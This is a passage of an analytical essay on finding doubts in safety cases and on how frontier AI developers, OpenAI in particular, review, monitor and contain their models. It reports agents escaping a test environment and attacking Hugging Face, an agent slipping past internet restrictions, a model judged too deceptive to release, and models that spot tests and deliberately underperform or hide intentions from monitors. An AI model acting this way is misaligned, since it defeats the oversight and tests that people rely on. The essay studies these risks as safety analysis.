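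Rohlinger and colleagues proposed replacing such judgements with software. They trained classifiers mainly on doubts that the reviewers had scored alike, then tested them on the rest. They report that their program's scores matched each reviewer's more closely than the reviewers' scores matched each other. But they had selected the test doubts largely because the reviewers disagreed about them, so almost any third set of scores would have matched better. Their preferred version also gave the top score in 169 of 184 ratings of the flaw and the reason, compared with 102 and 125 for the two reviewers, so it would filter out few weak doubts.

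They also proposed separate measures of relevance and novelty. A doubt counts as more relevant the closer its meaning is, on average, to the elements of the safety case, and as more novel the further it is from existing doubts. These measures could help remove duplicates, but they have a serious weakness. The most valuable doubt may concern something the case never mentions, such as an overlooked hazard, so it could get a low score for relevance. Nonsense could also get a high score for novelty.

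If a model produces more doubts than engineers can investigate, someone has to decide which to examine first. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* describes using language models to estimate how likely each doubt about a safety case was to hold. The estimates were consistent, though not necessarily accurate. The models also rated all but one of the doubts as highly likely, so the ratings were little help in identifying the urgent ones.

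The studies that generated doubts used GPT-4 or GPT-4 Turbo, which much more capable models have since replaced. A current model might do considerably better, but we can't tell from these results by how much.

### What a fair test would measure

A fair test would count the real faults each group finds, because ratings depend too much on who gives them. Someone who takes no further part in the test could plant twenty faults in a safety case and its supporting documents, such as a test report for an old version, a missing hazard or a rule with an unstated exception. Comparable groups of engineers would then search the case for the same number of hours. One group would do an ordinary review, and the others would use the taxonomy, the cards or a language model. The case would have to be unpublished so the model could not have seen the original.

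The main result would be how many of the twenty faults each group found, but the researchers should also record how many doubts each group raised. If the group with the model found 14 faults by raising 300 doubts, and the ordinary reviewers found 12 by raising 30, a manager might reasonably prefer the ordinary review. The groups would probably also find faults that nobody had planted. Engineers who know the system should investigate these without knowing which group reported them. They can settle whether the testers used the wrong version of a program, for example, by checking the records.

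People who review a stranger's safety case have no reason to hide its faults, so researchers would learn little about defeater hacking from this test. To study that, they could ask other engineers to write a case for a system with known faults, and reward them if an assessor approves it. The researchers would then count how many of the faults the engineers had included in their own lists of doubts.

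Planted faults are limited because somebody has already thought of them. Researchers could instead test a method on documents written before a real accident and see whether it finds the cause. The Nimrod accident would be a poor choice, since many safety engineers know what happened and a language model's training data probably includes accounts of it. Incidents that companies have never made public would work better.

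Researchers can also estimate how many faults remain undiscovered by comparing the results of two teams that search separately. Suppose the first team finds 40 faults and the second finds 30, with 20 in common. The second team has found half of the first team's faults. If it has also found half of all the faults, the total is about 60. Together the teams have found 50 different faults, so about ten remain. The true number will be higher if some faults are hard for both teams to find, which is likely if they have had the same training or use the same language model.

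## 2024 to 2026: eliminative reasoning in safety cases for advanced AI

In 2024 researchers began to propose safety cases for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the day. Most later work builds on papers by Clymer and colleagues and by Buhl and colleagues. Both groups pointed to the use of safety cases in other safety-critical industries. The UK's AI Security Institute made safety cases a research programme that year, and its researchers have since published outline arguments. Anthropic and Google DeepMind include safety cases in their safety frameworks.

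Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, tell this history and argue that the AI researchers adopted the name but omitted much of the method. Most of the published arguments are about whether a finished model is safe to release, and the main evidence is that its developer tested it and found nothing wrong. The paper contrasts this with aircraft, which are safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout their development. Test flights without a crash are only a small part of the argument that an aircraft is safe.

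The case study by Feakins and colleagues covers two hazards, that a model could help someone build a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and that it could be deceptively aligned, appearing to share its developers' aims while pursuing different ones. They want the safety argument to be based on a risk assessment, in which the developer identifies hazards, sets an acceptable level of risk, and records how it controls and monitors each hazard. A developer working this way has to ask what could cause deception as well as whether a test detected any. Hilton and colleagues, who also write about AI safety cases, had listed how far training encourages deceptive behaviour as an open question, and Feakins and colleagues think a safety case should address questions like this. The case study draws on theoretical sketches, so it does not show whether a real developer could answer that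 question.

Clymer and colleagues also suggested that reviewers read "risk cases" alongside safety cases. Feakins and colleagues object that risk cases were meant to replace safety cases and that the Ministry of Defence rejected them. Their point about the history is fair, but the suggestion may still be useful. Haddon-Cave's Risk Case concluded that the risks were under control, whereas a separate argument that the system was dangerous would work more like a countercase in Assurance 2.0.

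### OpenAI's dissent report

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a testing environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. That September, OpenAI's post *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said that structured safety documentation "should be required" before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and training strengthens behaviour that scores well. OpenAI called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged how hard it would be to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

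OpenAI's training safety guidelines require a recorded search for counter-arguments, according to Bu Shuqing's Chinese news report *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*. When the safety documentation is complete, someone else looks for holes in the argument, assesses the risk independently, and writes a "dissent report". The training team has to respond. The documentation then goes to senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, and any one of them can stop the training run. If a problem that could invalidate the argument is found later, such as a new security vulnerability, OpenAI is supposed to activate a plan to pause all affected training.

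This resembles eliminative argumentation in that one person must look for ways the claim could be false, and others must answer in writing. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI's heading for this step is "Dissents (pre-mortems)". In a pre-mortem, people imagine that a project has already failed and explain why. But the dissenter starts only after the training team has written its argument, whereas Goodenough and colleagues ask the author to list doubts before counting any evidence as support. In Bu's account, the senior leaders make the decision, so an unanswered objection would stop a run only if one of them acted on it, whereas in Assurance 2.0 an open defeater automatically leaves the top claim unsupported.

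The September guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the use of finished models, as The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways* points out. They partly address the complaint that AI safety cases begin too late. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reported that the company had introduced safety cases. It also described a safety review that a model must pass to move from research to use by employees, and from there to public release.

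### Why the old motives return

The company that trains a model also writes the case for continuing, and it gains if that case is accepted. DT Next's *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security* describes emails in which two employees warned executives that OpenAI was not monitoring its newest models properly during tests. According to the employees, the executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so that the models could be released on time. A spokesperson said that OpenAI took such reports seriously but recognised "a need to move faster" on security.

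Companies sometimes resist commercial pressure to release a model. In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests found it more deceptive than its predecessor and too ready to go ahead without permission. Leveson's criticism still applies to such companies, because they choose which tests to run and how hard to look for problems.

Developers also have little operating history from which to calculate a probability of failure. Even the Nimrod's 30-year record was misleading because the aircraft had changed, and AI models change much faster. OpenAI was ready to replace GPT-6 Astra less than a month after releasing it, and it describes "emergent complexity" at each new level of capability. A good record for one model may therefore be weak evidence about the next. AI developers also have no equivalent of the aviation software guidelines, which require more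 assurance work for more serious risks.

Without a long record, developers rely on tests in which evaluators try to make the model do something dangerous. If the model doesn't do it, the model may lack the ability, or the test may have been too weak to reveal it. Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 50% chance that a model can carry out a certain kind of attack. She gives it a test that a capable model would fail 80% of the time, because the instructions are poor and the model has few tools. If the model fails, her confidence that it lacks the ability should rise only from 50% to about 56%. If it instead fails a better test, which a capable model would fail 10% of the time, her confidence should rise to about 91%.

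A second test helps only if it could reveal something that the first could not. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* takes a formula for this from Bloomfield and Rushby, where C is the claim and E₁ and E₂ are the two pieces of evidence:

P(C | E₂ and E₁) ÷ P(C | E₁) = P(E₂ | C and E₁) ÷ P(E₂ | E₁).

The left side is the factor by which the second piece of evidence raises confidence. If the evaluator repeats the weak test, and a model that failed it once would always fail it again, both probabilities on the right are 1 and she learns nothing. If she uses the better test, and its errors are independent of the first test's, the right side is 1 ÷ 0.6 and her confidence rises from 56% to about 93%.

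An AI model's results on different tests are hard to treat as independent. In its guidelines, OpenAI tells developers to track whether models recognise that they are being tested. A model that recognises tests and deliberately performs badly could fail all of them, however different they look. An evaluator who multiplied the results together would then be wrongly assuming independence, which is the mistake Littlewood and Wright warned about in arguments with two legs.

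### A claim about cyberattacks and its defeaters

In 2025, researchers at Arcadia Impact's AI Governance Taskforce published *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*. The paper applies Assurance 2.0 to an argument that a model is safe because it lacks the ability to cause a certain harm (an "inability" argument). The top claim is that deploying the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. Two claims support it: that the model would not help attackers carry out conventional attacks, even without safeguards, and that it poses no risk of novel ones.

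The argument comes from a published template, which Feakins and colleagues criticise for supporting the claim about novel attacks directly with evidence, without an argument explaining how the evidence bears on the claim. The Arcadia researchers supplied an argument, with invented details. Part of it is that the developer would need at most seven days to detect a new type of attack and take the model offline, and that a novel attack using the model would cause no more than $1 billion of harm in seven days.

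The seven-day limit rests on three claims about how the developer monitors incidents, revises its safety case and carries out an emergency protocol. Even if all three are true, the limit does not follow, because time may pass between the activities. If the activities take three, two and two days, and a manager waits a day before authorising the shutdown, the model stays online for eight days. The researchers therefore add a side-claim that the activities follow one another without delay. The limit then follows logically, and a reviewer can see that the side-claim needs support.

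The evidence for the emergency protocol is a successful test. Another side-claim is that the test represented real conditions. The researchers attach a defeater to this step: there is evidence that staff won't follow the protocol under pressure. The test report may be accurate, but staff in a drill know they are not cutting off paying customers. While the defeater is open, the seven-day limit and the top claim are unsupported.

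To address the doubt about staff under pressure, the developer could hold an unannounced drill on a busy day or make the system shut down automatically. A longer test report would not remove the doubt. OpenAI chose something like the second option for training. According to Bu, a run pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a priority alert within a set time. A change like this removes the doubt about staff but creates new ones, such as whether the alert will go off at all.

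The researchers defend the claim about the $1 billion limit by arguing that no past novel attack caused such a loss within seven days of its detection, so one that uses AI will not either. This is enumerative induction, and it has the same weakness as relying on the Nimrod's flying record. People carried out the earlier attacks, whereas an AI model might work faster or attack more targets at once. The researchers also note that the argument considers only financial harm, so an attack on hospitals could kill people without counting against the claim. They accept that the argument is incomplete and that a reviewer could add further defeaters.

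In their example, the researchers assumed that an inability argument might be adequate for the models of 2025. After the attack on Hugging Face, the developer of a comparable model could hardly claim that the model was unable to carry out cyberattacks. The developer would instead need to argue that safeguards prevent the model from causing the harm (a "control" argument) or that the model could cause it but will not (a "trustworthiness" argument). The researchers had expected developers to need these arguments as models became more capable.

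### Confidence in numbers and the order of doubts

The researchers also tried to measure how much confidence their argument justified. They compared the problem to weather forecasting. A forecaster who predicts sun and has been right 19 times out of 20 can report 95% confidence in the prediction, a figure that describes the forecasting, not the weather. Similarly, a developer can make a strong claim, such as "the system poses no cyber risk", with less confidence, or a weaker claim about the probability of a given loss with more confidence.

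For a fragment with only seven components, the researchers calculated that 95% confidence in the top claim requires about 99.3% confidence in each component. Multiplying the confidences and adding up the doubts give nearly the same answer. They doubt that anyone could justify such high figures, especially for claims about the future. Using the formula that Bloomfield and Rushby now prefer would not produce better figures for its inputs.

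Practitioners seem to share this doubt. The Arcadia researchers cite interviews with 19 people about how they gain confidence in safety cases. Thirteen viewed numerical methods negatively, one viewed them positively, and five had no clear opinion. The one supporter had used Bayesian networks and found that experts could supply useful probabilities. At most two of the 19 named the Assurance 2.0 framework as a way of gaining confidence.

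The researchers adapted the Delphi method to make the figures less dependent on one person's judgement. In a Delphi study, experts make estimates separately, see a summary of one another's answers and reasons, and then revise their own. The researchers used language models in place of the experts. A regulator could then repeat the exercise and read the reasoning behind each figure, which is rarely possible with a panel of people.

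A repeatable estimate is not necessarily accurate. Models that learned from similar text may agree because they share a mistake, and several rounds of discussion could make them more confident in it. Including the model under assessment or a close relative on the panel is also a problem. If the top claim is that this model can be trusted, its estimates are worth little until someone has shown that the claim is true.

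The researchers found rough estimates more useful for deciding which doubts to tackle first. They considered four things: how much a defeater could lower confidence in the top claim, whether it could make the argument logically unsound, how likely it is to succeed, and how much work it would take to resolve. Suppose one doubt would break the seven-day limit and takes two days to investigate, while another concerns a minor supporting document and takes a month. If both are equally likely to be right, the first should clearly take priority. Hobbs and colleagues used numbers in a similar way.

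Taking account of how much work each doubt needs when deciding which to address first is sensible if every doubt will eventually receive attention. If there is a release date, this approach could leave the hardest doubts until the last week, when the developer has most reason to accept them as residual risks. The developer could guard against this by requiring an answer to any doubt that would make the argument unsound, however long the answer takes.

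### Challengers from outside the company

The Arcadia researchers think that developers inevitably have blind spots about their own systems. They recommend a "dialectical method", in which challengers explicitly aim to find flaws in the developer's reasoning. Some challengers can work for the developer, but the researchers think the search will be neither comprehensive nor credible unless outsiders take part. They call these outsiders "safety-case red-teamers", after the security specialists who attack a system to expose its weaknesses.

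In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes their tasks. METR will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and Goodfire will analyse models during training. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's alignment tests, which is the closest of the four tasks to searching for doubts that nobody has raised. Apollo Research will investigate whether models could secretly work against their developers.

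Apollo's assessment has four claims, which Mowshowitz quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*:

- Training did not give models an incentive for subversion.
- Strong tests do not bring out subversion.
- Models have not attempted subversion during internal use.
- The reasoning behind subversion would be detectable.

These claims partly depend on one another. If a model can plan subversion without revealing it in the written reasoning that OpenAI monitors, the fourth claim is false and the evidence for the second and third is much weaker, because both depend on someone noticing the subversion. OpenAI acknowledges that a model that leaves out its intention to cheat is harder to monitor than one that writes it down. An assessor who listed the doubts about each claim separately would find this doubt under three of them, and she should investigate it first and count it only once.

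The agreement gives Apollo six people inside OpenAI for four months, and Apollo is to publish two reports that include the questions it could not assess. Including those questions is useful because readers can distinguish doubts the assessors investigated from those they could not. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information but not merely unfavourable findings, and Apollo can explain how any removals affect its conclusions. Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors but complains that they lack the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged in September.

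Insiders who work with outside challengers also need to know what they may share. In 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, including Jasmine Wang, who had co-led its safety case programme. In the open letter *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote that people who work on safety depend on close collaboration with outside experts, and that their dismissal would make colleagues afraid to continue it. In a statement quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, OpenAI accused them of mishandling sensitive information, and the company denies that it fired anyone for raising safety concerns. Whichever account is right, engineers who are unsure of the rules may keep their doubts to themselves.

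### Recording what the decision-maker does not understand

Outside challengers cannot help much if the person who approves the system doesn't understand their objections or, like QinetiQ's representatives in the Nimrod case, doesn't read the reports. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) see this problem as a growing risk because AI companies make decisions quickly and language models can now produce safety documents that look coherent even if nobody understands them.

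Barrett and colleagues want each decision-maker to write a Personal Understanding Statement, a small assurance case whose top claim is that she understands enough to make the decision. She supports the claim by showing that she can explain the safety argument, reason with it, make predictions from it, challenge it and revise it. She also keeps a register of what she does not understand and whether it matters.

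The statement includes a place to record "felt unease", which Barrett and colleagues treat as a way to discover defeaters. A manager who is uncomfortable with a claim about monitoring, but can't yet explain why, can record her unease there, and an engineer can try to find its cause. Most safety cases have no place for such a concern. The BlackBerry QNX programmers could have used something similar to record the concern they thought too small to report.

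Barrett and colleagues also tell safety case authors to search for "felicitous falsehoods", the philosopher Catherine Elgin's term for simplifications that are untrue but may be true enough. One example is the side-claim that three emergency activities follow one another without delay. Every company has some delay, but the claim may be true enough if the gaps add up to an hour, and not if they add up to a day. Recording the simplification means someone has to decide whether it is true enough. Barrett and colleagues considered this search one of their most valuable additions to ordinary safety case practice.

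Their main example is RobotCorp, a fictional company that makes robots to work alongside people and wants an AI agent to write the robots' code. The risk is that the agent schemes, meaning it secretly pursues aims of its own. The example safety case keeps its unresolved doubts visible. One open defeater is that nobody has derived the case's numerical target. If the case left this out, a reader might assume that someone had calculated the target from the harm a robot could do.

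Other entries concern a claim that the company can take the agent out of service. Barrett and colleagues discuss three challenges about timing: the delay between detection and response, growth in the agent's capabilities during the period the claim covers, and code that is already in shipped products. Switching off the agent would not affect a robot already running its code in a customer's factory. They also withdrew an inherited justification for relying on human oversight, instead of leaving it in place with a reassuring note.

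Barrett and colleagues found that writing all this down led them to change the decision, the system and the safety argument. But the company they analysed was fictional, they played the relevant roles themselves, and nobody has yet taken the tests they devised for decision-makers. The example shows that an author can record such doubts, but not that a busy executive would do so honestly or that the register would change her mind.

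### Can anyone list the doubts about a poorly understood system?

The main objection to using eliminative reasoning for advanced AI is that nobody understands the models well enough to list the ways they could be dangerous. OpenAI's guidelines include a heading on "residual risk completeness", and Mowshowitz responded that he continues to "worry about the enumeration pattern". He doubts that even the full set of guidelines would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system.

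The objection is more serious for AI than for the keypad or the collider. A missing item on the keypad's list was probably another ordinary way to press the wrong key. A more capable model may do something that no earlier model could, so developers would not think of that doubt from their experience with earlier models. A scheming model could also look for whatever its developers left off the list. Assurance 2.0 has the same problem, which Rushby had already recognised in self-driving cars.

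One approach is to make the argument depend as little as possible on the model. In 2024, Bloomfield and Rushby set out a dependability view of AI assurance, which assumes that nobody can understand AI components as thoroughly as critical components require. They would place little trust in the AI and surround it with simpler guard systems that engineers can understand and check. Engineers would then list doubts mainly about these guards. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that this is difficult when the guard itself needs AI, as when a car has to recognise other vehicles.

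OpenAI reasons in a similar way about training. It relies heavily on isolating its models because it cannot yet rely fully on their alignment, and it looks for gaps in that isolation by having its strongest models try to escape. Engineers know far more about computer networks than about a model's motives, so this approach leaves a shorter list of doubts. But the list can still be incomplete. In September 2026, two months after the attack on Hugging Face, an agent got through a gap in OpenAI's internet restrictions and queried a public chatbot. OpenAI now warns against relying on isolation alone.

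Outside challengers are another partial answer, because they may think of dangers that the developer missed. In principle, researchers could also use the overlap between two independent searches to estimate how many doubts remain. But OpenAI's four assessors mostly have different tasks, so a small overlap between their findings would be weak evidence that many doubts remain. The assessors may also share the developer's assumptions, since AI safety is a small field and people move between the companies and the organisations that assess them. Balesni, for example, was a founding member of Apollo before he joined OpenAI.

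Feakins and colleagues would answer that developers should keep revising a safety case for as long as the system exists, so they can add unforeseen doubts after the first warning sign. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had criticised safety cases for their "epistemic effects" and thought that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that the purpose of a safety case is to collect evidence about risks throughout development. Revision works well for faults that cause small incidents first, but it offers little protection if the first sign of a danger is a catastrophe or if a model conceals the signs.

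Barrett and colleagues suggest another response: an inability to understand a highly advanced AI may itself be useful to know. Someone who cannot produce a credible list of doubts has learned that she has no basis for confidence, and she can refuse to proceed on that ground. This is the most convincing of the replies because it does not assume that the list is complete. Refusing on that ground is difficult, however. At OpenAI, the leaders who can veto a training run all work for the company that wants to complete it, and "we do not understand this well enough" is harder to defend to colleagues than a specific fault.
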